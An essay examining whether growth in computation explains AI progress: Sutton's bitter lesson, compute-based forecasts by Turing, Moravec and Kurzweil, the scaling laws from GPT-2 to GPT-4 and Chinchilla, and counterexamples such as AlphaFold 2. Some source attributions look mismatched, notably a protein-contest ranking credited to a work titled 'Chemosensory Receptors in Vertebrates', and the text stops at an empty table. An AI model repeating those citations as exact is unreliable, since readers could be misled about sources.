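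Neural networks then replaced the phrase tables. Google reported in 2016 that its neural system made about 60% fewer errors than its phrase-based one, as judged by people comparing translations of simple sentences. The new system had fewer separate parts for engineers to design, but it still learned from millions of sentences translated by humans, so Rogers's loophole fully applies.

### How far the cases support the lesson

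The lesson as stated has three parts: a general method wins, it wins because computation has grown, and the knowledge it replaces had stopped helping or begun to hurt. The evidence from Go supports all three, and DeepMind's comparisons separate the effect of training on human games from the effect of a better network. The evidence from vision comes close to supporting all three, although AlexNet needed a huge labelled dataset as much as fast chips.

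Chess is a mixed case. Learned evaluation beat expert evaluation by a wide margin and replaced it, but the search around it still uses many chess-specific refinements. AlphaZero, which used the most general method, led only briefly.

Speech and translation support the weaker claim that learning beats hand-written rules. Computation mattered there too, but IBM's translation system learned from the Canadian Parliament's proceedings in English and French. Without that text, it would have had nothing to learn from, even with ten times the computers. Compute and data grew together, so nobody can tell from these two cases how much each contributed to the gains.

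The cases are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Statistical translation came directly out of IBM's speech work. Speech, vision, Go and translation then all changed within about six years because of one advance, deep networks trained on graphics processors or similar chips. A sceptic could reasonably count two or three separate victories instead of five.

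Sutton chose his examples in 2019, when he knew how each had turned out, and he chose problems with clear scores and either plentiful data or a perfect simulator. Nielsen objects that nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators by deep learning, and that in factoring large numbers, human mathematical insight has achieved far more than faster hardware. He answers the defence that these problems aren't AI by arguing that the label then covers only the problems on which hand-written methods struggle. He also cites physicists who found that some simulations were nearly hopeless until they built in the known symmetries. This is a good objection to using "70 years of AI research" as evidence about computing in general, but it is weaker against a claim about perception, language and games, where people can do the task but can't write down how.

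A fairer test would use cases where the contest between computation and built-in knowledge was still undecided when Sutton's essay appeared. One was the chess engine Stockfish, which replaced its handcrafted evaluation of positions with a neural network within five years. Another was the use of convolution in computer vision. The vision transformer, which Google researchers built without convolution in 2020, did worse than convolutional networks when both were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better after training on about 300 million. Sutton would have predicted both results, but they come from fields he had already chosen because general methods were winning there.

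## How early forecasts based on computing power turned out

Forecasts are a harder test than past cases because forecasters must commit before they know the result. From 1950 onwards, several people predicted that machines would become intelligent once computers had enough storage or speed, and most gave a number and a date.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated neural network called the perceptron. After about fifty tries, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. A version that could read and write was expected to be ready in about a year, for $100,000, and later versions were expected to recognise people and translate speech.

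Rosenblatt gave no figure for the computation this would take, and his hardware was tiny. His Mark I Perceptron had 400 light sensors, 512 middle units and 8 outputs. Only the connections from the middle units to the outputs could learn, so it had about 4,000 adjustable weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million parameters.

Rosenblatt proved that his learning rule would find a working set of weights whenever one existed. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert asked what would happen to those weights as the pictures got bigger. Suppose a network has to say whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd, and each middle unit checks whether every point in some set is lit. One correct solution has a unit for every possible set, and gives a unit that checks k points the weight

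(−2)^(k−1).

The largest weight is 8 for a picture of four points, and about 10¹²⁰ for the 400 points in the Mark I's input. Minsky and Papert proved that a network of this kind can't avoid such growth, so its success on a small picture doesn't show that it will work on a large one.

Minsky and Papert also suspected, though only as an intuition, that adding more layers wouldn't help. They were wrong. A network with enough layers can work out whether an odd or even number of 400 points are lit by combining the points in pairs, which takes 399 simple steps, although learning to do this from examples is still hard. Many-layered networks now recognise faces and translate speech, but getting there took over fifty years and far more computation than Rosenblatt had.

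### Turing's billion bits

Alan Turing predicted in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits would play the imitation game well. In this game, a person types questions to a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected an average questioner to have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

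Turing's storage forecast was accurate. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, about the memory of a good home computer in 2000. But no program that year came close to playing the game as well as he had predicted. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. That is far better than Turing predicted, but it came about 25 years later than he expected. It also took much more storage. Even GPT-3, an earlier model, needs 2.8 × 10¹² bits if each parameter uses 16 bits, or 2,800 times his figure.

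Turing thought the main obstacle was programming rather than speed, since the parts of computers already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years to write a billion digits, even if they threw nothing away. He proposed building a program like a child's mind and teaching it instead. He was right that learning would have to replace hand-programming, but he had no estimate of how much computation the learning would take.

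### Moravec's million-fold gap

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, argued that AI was failing mainly because its computers were about a million times too slow. The eye sends the brain about ten images a second, each with a million points. Moravec guessed that the visual system applies a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each image, or 10,000 operations a second. Stanford's PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds for one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow, or somewhat over 100,000 times if it could skip parts of the picture. A second estimate, from the rate at which 40 billion neurons could switch on and off, also gave a gap of about a million.

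Moravec compared the problem to flight, where inventors with weak engines needed clever wings, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly." He expected computing to get a thousand times cheaper in ten years, so a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain by about 1986.

Moravec's adviser was John McCarthy, who had given AI its name and believed that existing computers were fast enough. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times more processing power. He called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false". But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in processing power.

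McCarthy also argued from Moravec's own numbers. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take about 44 hours, or nine on a newer machine. If vision lacked only speed, Moravec should have been able to get a full interpretation of one photograph by leaving the computer running that long. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

The argument shows that Moravec didn't have the program, but more speed might still have helped him find it. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics processors, which could do at most 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time at their rated speed. A computer doing a million operations a second would need up to 48,000 years to do as many, or nearly 5,000 if the chips reached only a tenth of their rated speed. Both men were partly right, because ideas were missing as well as speed. Few AI researchers in 1976 knew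 of any way to train a network with several layers.

Moravec kept revising his figures. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled how the requirement rose and the date moved back.

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | When a machine would reach it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10¹² | About 1986, for $1 million | In 1990 this still cost about $1 billion in personal computers |
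| Late 1970s | 10¹² | About 20 years later, in a supercomputer | ASCI Red, an American supercomputer, passed it in 1996 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Before 2010, for $10 million | Virginia Tech did it in 2004 for about $6 million |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Before 2030, in a home computer | A $2,000 graphics card passed it in 2025 |

Apart from the first, these are very good hardware forecasts. The 1988 row comes from *Mind Children*, in which Moravec expected machines to match people within forty years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay against predicting when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains, Eliezer Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec promise strong AI by about 2010. That misreads the book, which gave 2010 as the date when a supercomputer would have enough computing power for it.

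### The calculation from the retina

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) contains his best-known estimate. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second,

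or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Computers in AI laboratories ran at about 500 MIPS in 1998, so their speed had to increase 200,000-fold, or double 17.6 times, to match Moravec's estimate for the human brain. At one doubling a year, the rate he saw in the late 1990s, they would get there in about 2016. At the slower 1980s rate of one every 18 months, they would get there in about 2024, and Moravec himself predicted the 2020s.

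Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion operations a second. Its price is worth about $1,000 in 1998 money, Moravec's threshold for a cheap machine. The card reaches this speed only when it performs the same operation on many numbers at once, so it isn't quite the general-purpose computer he had in mind, but neural networks require that kind of computation.

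Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is much weaker than the forecast for chips. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. At a quarter of a millimetre thick, that would make the brain only about 5,500 times the retina's size, not 100,000 times. Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes a later version in which he counted only the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry, which gives a ratio of 75,000. Commenting on the 1998 article, Anders Sandberg noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10 billion MIPS, based on the signals passing between groups of brain cells. Estimates from these methods range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS.

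Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly be using his brain for chess at one thirtieth efficiency. But he had no way to measure that efficiency, and could equally well have assumed one three-hundredth.

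Even a large error in the estimate of the computing power required changes the forecast date surprisingly little. A ten-thousand-fold error shifts the date by about 13 years if computers double in speed every year, or 28 years at the recent rate of 1.39 times a year. Such forecasts are therefore unlikely to be far off, but a roughly correct date is also weak evidence that the estimate of the brain's computing power was correct.

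### What the estimate left out

Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but training has turned out to require more. GPT-3 uses about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or two for each parameter, so a machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second could in principle produce nearly 300 tokens a second. The same machine would take about 100 years to train GPT-3, and about 32,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size of recent runs.

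He did expect training to need more computing power than the robot itself had. He thought factory supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power would process large sets of examples, and manufacturers would copy the result into every robot. This is very close to what AI companies now do. A computer of that size would train GPT-3 in 36 days but would take 32 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. He never worked out the total computation that training would need, and he based his date for human-level machines on the price of the robot's computer, not the factory's. Forecasters after 2018, such as Cotra, started from training compute instead.

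The economist Robin Hanson raised another objection in the comments. If progress follows the speed of each researcher's computer, he asked, why not fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers? Moravec replied with a simple model in which computing costs halve every year and 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in year 20. With 125 researchers, each with eight times the computing power, it could arrive in year 17, and with ten, in year 14. But he didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error, so he conceded that developing ideas takes work as well as hardware.

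Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing speed limited progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought depended on knowledge, and Hanson saw no reason for faster computers to help with those. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He expected a future robot industry to gather much of this knowledge. Instead, most of it came from text that people had put on the internet for other reasons.

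McCarthy still maintained in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (McCarthy, 2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He thought human-level AI needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive. When a program needed far more computation than a person does, he took this as a sign that its designers didn't understand the task.

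The known programs need far more computation than a 1977 computer could do, though no experiment can rule out an undiscovered one that would run on it. At a million operations a second, GPT-3 would take four days to produce a single token. McCarthy also hoped that better understanding would let chess programs do far less computation, but AlphaZero did more than Deep Blue. His view that new ideas were needed held up better, since the transformer was still ten years away.

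### Kurzweil and Legg

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2019 and machines to pass the Turing test, a version of the imitation game, by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, under rules that let the judges question it for hours rather than minutes. The bet was still open as of October 2026.

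In 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he estimated performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2019 did around 1.3 × 10¹³, about 1,500 times too few. His prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 looks far more reasonable now than it did in 1999, but even if it comes true, the calculation behind it was wrong.

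Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, credits Kurzweil's book with starting his own thinking. On his blog in 2011, he gave human-level AI a mean date of 2028 and a most likely date of 2025, and expected an impressive early version within eight years. In 2023 he told Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Legg reasoned that computation and data would keep growing exponentially, making algorithms that could use both more valuable. He also expected that by the 2020s computers could learn from more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Of these forecasts, Legg's came closest to what happened, because it took learning and data into account. GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, close to when he expected the early version.

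### Whether the right decade confirms the reasoning

Moravec's reputation has risen with the success of large models. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that his forecasts "are holding up". It also says he predicted insect-level systems in the 2010s, though he thought computers had already reached that level by 1998. *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes an essay by Samuel Albanie, a former computer-vision researcher who was persuaded of the importance of compute in 2021, when a simple system with far more pretraining compute beat his carefully designed one. Albanie treats Moravec's 1976 paper as an early statement of the truth. *The compute theory of everything* responds that enough compute is necessary but not sufficient, which is close to what McCarthy conceded in 1976.

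Moravec deserves credit for his hardware forecast. He extended the trend nearly thirty years ahead when major articles were warning that progress in chips might end within a decade. His inference from computing power to intelligence fared much worse. By 2005 an American supercomputer was already doing more than 10¹⁴ operations a second, but nobody had a program that would have made it intelligent.

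He had expected to wait for cheap machines because he thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person. Companies spent far more than that, since a single trained model can serve millions of users. That mistake should have made his date too late, but he also left out training, which should have made it too early, so the two errors partly cancelled.

Selection is also a problem. *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of past forecasts, found that experts disagreed widely and did no better than non-experts, and that predictions tended to place AI 15 to 25 years ahead. With enough such forecasts, someone will eventually name the right decade by chance. Kurzweil, Legg and Moravec all relied on the same falling price of computation, and Legg took the idea partly from Kurzweil, so their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than a single forecast.

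Moravec's predictions about what machines would do test his reasoning better than his predictions about how fast they would run. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, he expected person-sized robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard to be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the rubbish by 2010, and a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040. He had compared machines overtaking people to a flood that covers arithmetic first, then chess and theorem-proving, and finally movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Machines did overtake people at chess early, but they could converse fluently well before a robot could clean a house. They learned to converse by predicting text, not by first acquiring the abilities of lizards and other animals.

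## What GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 showed about scale

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast progress in AI from the falling price of computers and left other people to write the programs. OpenAI tested the scaling hypothesis by paying to train larger models. Researchers published scaling curves before most of the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so their predictions can be compared with the results.

### The curves before the bet

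The first broad evidence came from the Chinese search company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition. They roughly doubled the portion of the data used at each step and picked the best network size each time, which took about 50 years of processor time in total. In every field, the error fell as a power law of the amount of data.

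| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a picture | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Transcribing speech | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 39,000 times |

In the last column, which extends each curve well beyond the measurements, text prediction improves most slowly with data. Text was still the task OpenAI bet on, and the case for it rested on the pretraining argument and the amount of text available.

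Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent on word prediction. This suggested that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the better one to stay better on larger ones. But none of the networks was a transformer, the design that mattered most. The rule failed for transformers when Gundlach and colleagues later measured a steeper curve for them than for the LSTM.

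OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Better chips explained part of this, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop.

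OpenAI's figures implied that the largest training runs could not keep growing tenfold a year for long. The hardware behind them cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Starting from $5 million and growing tenfold a year, a single run would need a trillion dollars of hardware in a little over five years, unless chips became much cheaper. In a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, Carey (2018) warned that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

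Carey was right. GPT-3 appeared two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero but used only about twice as much compute. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have used several hundred times as much. According to Epoch AI (2026), the training compute of leading language models has since grown about fivefold a year.

### GPT-2 and the need for money

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained in four sizes on text from about eight million web pages. Loss fell with each increase in size, on both the training text and held-out text, which suggested that even the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was too small to fit its training data fully. That model answered only about 4% of a set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random. But the smallest model had answered under 1% of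 the questions correctly, so believers in scale could point to the improvement.

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI, until then a non-profit, created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computational power, and that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned". It expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

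Fortune (2019) gives two other reasons. Elon Musk, the largest early donor, had cut back his commitment in 2018, and OpenAI's rivals often belonged to companies with their own cloud computing businesses, so they didn't pay market rates for computers. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In October, Altman said that even this would not be nearly enough (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*).

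*The Scaling Hypothesis* interprets the new structure as a startup's bet on a truth that its rivals didn't believe. Gwern adds that OpenAI had little to lose if scaling failed, because it could never have beaten DeepMind by copying DeepMind's approach.

### Kaplan's curves and GPT-3

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a formula OpenAI could use to decide how to spend the money. They had trained transformers with under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, provided there was enough text and training time. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on the loss.

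"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." With ten times the compute, it recommended training a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. It also recommended stopping while the loss was still about 10% above where it would eventually settle.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that its own curves disagreed at large scale. Under its recipe for dividing compute between model size and training text, the text grew so slowly that, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, it could no longer support the loss that the compute curve predicted. The paper conjectured that this point, at a loss of about 1.7, might be where transformers had learned everything reliable that text could teach, but warned that the compute estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 soon reached a loss of about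 1.73 with 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. If the conjecture had been right, GPT-3 would have been close to that limit.

GPT-3 is the best experiment in the series because OpenAI trained eight sizes of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same data. Given a few examples, the largest added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80% of the time. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. The largest model also scored 71% on a trivia test, slightly better than a system that could look up the answers. But its abilities were very uneven, and it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

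Training GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million, according to an estimate Gwern cites. OpenAI published no blog post about the paper, and Gwern recalls that many researchers thought the model wasted computing power on moderate benchmark gains. Half a year later the paper won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying the result had been obvious. The early sceptics had a point, since GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend on one standard test of next-word prediction. The standard tests hardly measured the abilities that later impressed people.

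In Gwern's account, Google failed to build GPT-3 first because it lacked conviction about scaling. DeepMind held the weak scaling hypothesis, and Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, was too focused on products to spend heavily on an idea it considered speculative. In October 2020 he noted that nobody had yet built anything close to GPT-3.

Gwern was right about that, but he underestimated how quickly beliefs would change. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, that November and December, and published it a year later. He had also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, but by 2022 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Facebook had all built models of about the same size or larger. Lack of belief therefore delayed other labs by months. Money explains little of the delay, since GPT-3 was cheap by Google's standards.

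### Chinchilla

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that all these models were badly proportioned. They had trained more than 400 models, varying the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D separately, and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The first number is the lowest possible loss. The second term is the extra loss from a network that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, because each parameter needs about two operations when the network reads a token and four more when it learns from that token. A laboratory with a fixed computing budget can therefore train on more text only if it makes the network smaller.

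| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | 0.061 | 0.251 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 25 × 10²³ | 0.042 | 0.192 |

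Gopher was held back mostly by a shortage of training text, which a bigger network couldn't fix. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher but trained on nearly five times as much text, which by the formula removed about a fifth of the loss above the floor. It also did better on tests, scoring about 67% on a wide-ranging exam of academic subjects, against Gopher's 60%. PaLM used four times Chinchilla's compute, but the formula puts its loss only slightly lower.

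Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the fitted numbers were inaccurate, so the table is only a rough guide. Their own fit supported DeepMind's main advice of about 20 tokens of text per parameter. With GPT-3's training compute, that means about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Kaplan's formulas would have given about 300 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, so OpenAI had already chosen a smaller model and more text than its own formulas recommended.

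Hoffmann's team thought Kaplan's team had made a mistake by training models of every size on the same schedule, which made short runs look worse than they were. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results and attributed the difference to other details, including leaving part of the network's computation out of the count and not tuning the training settings enough for each model size.

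Chinchilla refuted the idea that scale means the number of parameters, and with it Kaplan's remark that big models may be more important than big data. The strong scaling hypothesis still held, since a plain transformer improved predictably with compute, and improved faster once DeepMind divided the compute properly between parameters and text. But the correction made text much more important. With 100 times the compute, Kaplan's recipe needs 3.5 times as much text and Chinchilla's needs ten times as much, so a laboratory using Chinchilla's recipe runs out of text sooner. The episode also weakens any argument from a smooth curve, because Kaplan's fit was excellent over many orders of magnitude, yet several laboratories spent millions of dollars following wrong advice based on it.

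### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report contains the strongest evidence in the series that engineers can predict the effects of scale. OpenAI fitted a power law to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve very closely predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of company code. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems.

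Other abilities were harder to predict. In one test, a person accepts a bet with poor odds and happens to win, and the model has to judge whether the decision was a good one. Before GPT-4, larger models had been getting worse at this because the lucky result misled them more. GPT-4 reversed the trend and got nearly all of the questions right.

Forecasting was harder for outsiders. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, written after GPT-3, extended its benchmark scores to larger models and judged that a model trained with 100 times GPT-3's compute was unlikely to beat many of the benchmarks. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used about 70 times GPT-3's compute. It scored 95% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, which is about what people score. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, it scored 87.5%, against 94% for people. The forecast was therefore somewhat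 too pessimistic, but reasonable given that it was based on a single family of models.

OpenAI's report gave no figures for GPT-4's size, training data or compute. Because of this, in *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4*, a forecaster who had used scaling laws to predict the model's properties could check only some of his predictions. The claim that GPT-4 stayed on the scaling curve therefore depends on OpenAI's own statement and a graph that gives no units for compute.

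### From GPT-4.5 to the models of 2026

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the last model OpenAI presented mainly as a larger pretraining run. Karpathy estimated that its pretraining used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, and he found everything about it a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. It scored 37% on a 2024 mathematics competition, up from 9% for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87%.

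A tenfold increase is only a little over half the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale, and on Kaplan's curve it should cut the loss by about 10%. The modest improvement was therefore what the curve predicted, though many people took it as evidence that scaling had stalled. OpenAI learned that money spent training a small model to reason had improved mathematical ability far more than money spent enlarging a big one.

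Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had put its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. It was the first main GPT release to use less compute than its predecessor. This is evidence against the simplest version of the scaling hypothesis, in which each advance needs a bigger training run, but it is only weak evidence about whether bigger runs still help.

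Progress didn't slow. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. Training compute for leading models also grew during this period, so the index alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from scale and how much from the new method used to train reasoning models.

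### Gwern's predictions of 2022

Shortly after Chinchilla, Gwern made a list of guesses about the next two years, and he later added comments on some of them.

| Prediction (May 2022) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google and others followed |
| Google's PaLM will remain the largest "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters on every token | Right among models whose size is public |
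| Video generation will be the next field to fall | Right. OpenAI showed its Sora model in February 2024 |
| Automated theorem proving may be about to take off | Right. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Mostly wrong. Waymo was giving 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024 |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them, with no special research | Gwern in 2025: "not yet proven" |
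| Models will learn continually as a natural result of scale | Gwern: supported by research, "but not used in practice yet" |

Gwern calls the first row his most important mistake. He expected scaling to succeed technically but wrongly thought companies would keep it hidden. The list sets no thresholds for success and gives few compute figures, so a stricter judge could mark several rows differently.

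The last two rows matter most for the strong hypothesis because they predict that robustness and continual learning will come from scale alone. Someone who believed only that AI was improving quickly might have predicted better video or mathematics, but this prediction required believing that scale solves problems nobody has worked on directly. Neither had clearly happened by 2025, although Gwern points out that laboratories had meanwhile turned to small models, so nobody had properly tested the robustness prediction.

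### What changed along with size

Only comparisons within one family of models isolate the effect of scale. GPT-3's eight sizes shared their data and design, as did the models within each of Chinchilla's test series. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in its data, its ability to accept images, its training on human feedback, and probably its design. OpenAI's models improved greatly from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra as its spending rose, but this is weaker evidence for the effect of scale than the same improvement in a controlled experiment would be.

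Training on human feedback could do more than a hundredfold increase in size to make a model follow instructions, but it seems to add much less to its knowledge. In 2022 OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on people's demonstrations and on their rankings of its answers. Other people, judging how well the models followed instructions, preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI found that GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions was 73.7% before training on feedback and 74.0% after.

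Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the past decade to larger scale. This split assumes that the gains from scale and from better algorithms can be separated, but the transformer's advantage grew with compute, so part of the improvement came from the two in combination.

A cleaner test would be to train GPT-3's 2020 design on the same kind of text, with as much compute as a 2026 model, and compare the two. This would require a laboratory to spend a great deal of money on a model it knew was obsolete, and none has reported doing so.

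## Where built-in knowledge was decisive

OpenAI could keep enlarging its language models because people had already written trillions of words for them to learn from. Most fields have far less data, and in several of them the best systems relied heavily on human knowledge of the problem. These systems are the strongest counterexamples to the bitter lesson, although in some fields the advantage of built-in knowledge lasted only about a year.

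### Brooks and Whiteson against Sutton

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that deep learning still relies on human ingenuity, but in a different place. For instance, people build convolution into image networks so that the networks don't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thinks that learning this from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the rest of the network's design, decide how to train it and label its training pictures.

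One of Brooks's examples is colour constancy, people's ability to see that an object is red in almost any light. An image network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do that, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Developers could fix the error with more labelled pictures or with a processing stage that works out true colours, and Brooks counts both as building in knowledge. But a labeller only has to recognise a stop sign, while the designer of a colour stage has to understand how people see red. Sutton's argument depends on people being much better at recognising things than at explaining how they do it.

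The Oxford computer scientist Shimon Whiteson also disagreed strongly with Sutton in a series of Twitter posts that month. He argued that researchers tried many kinds of built-in knowledge and threw out the 99% that failed, but that the 1% they kept matters as much to modern AI as computing power does. He objected to Sutton's remark that modern vision networks use "only" convolution and certain invariances, arguing that the networks would not have succeeded without them. He also drew the opposite conclusion from Sutton about complexity, saying that the more complex the world is, the more hopeless search and learning become without good inductive biases to narrow the possibilities.

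Sutton's supporters can answer that the surviving 1% is unusually general. Convolution works on almost any picture, while a rule about rooks works only in chess. But that answer makes the lesson a matter of degree, and designers still have to decide which knowledge to keep. The first reader to comment on Brooks's essay suggested building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but added that how to do so wasn't at all obvious.

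### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for over 50 years. Measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so by 2021 biologists had measured the shapes of about 100,000 unique proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to solving structure prediction for single proteins in 2020 at CASP14, a blind contest on newly measured structures. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. DeepMind also reported a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on GDT, which measures how much of a predicted structure lies close to the real one. In the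 contest's overall ranking, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the second team 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

Its designers built in three main pieces of knowledge.

| Structure | What the designers knew | How AlphaFold 2 uses it |
|---|---|---|
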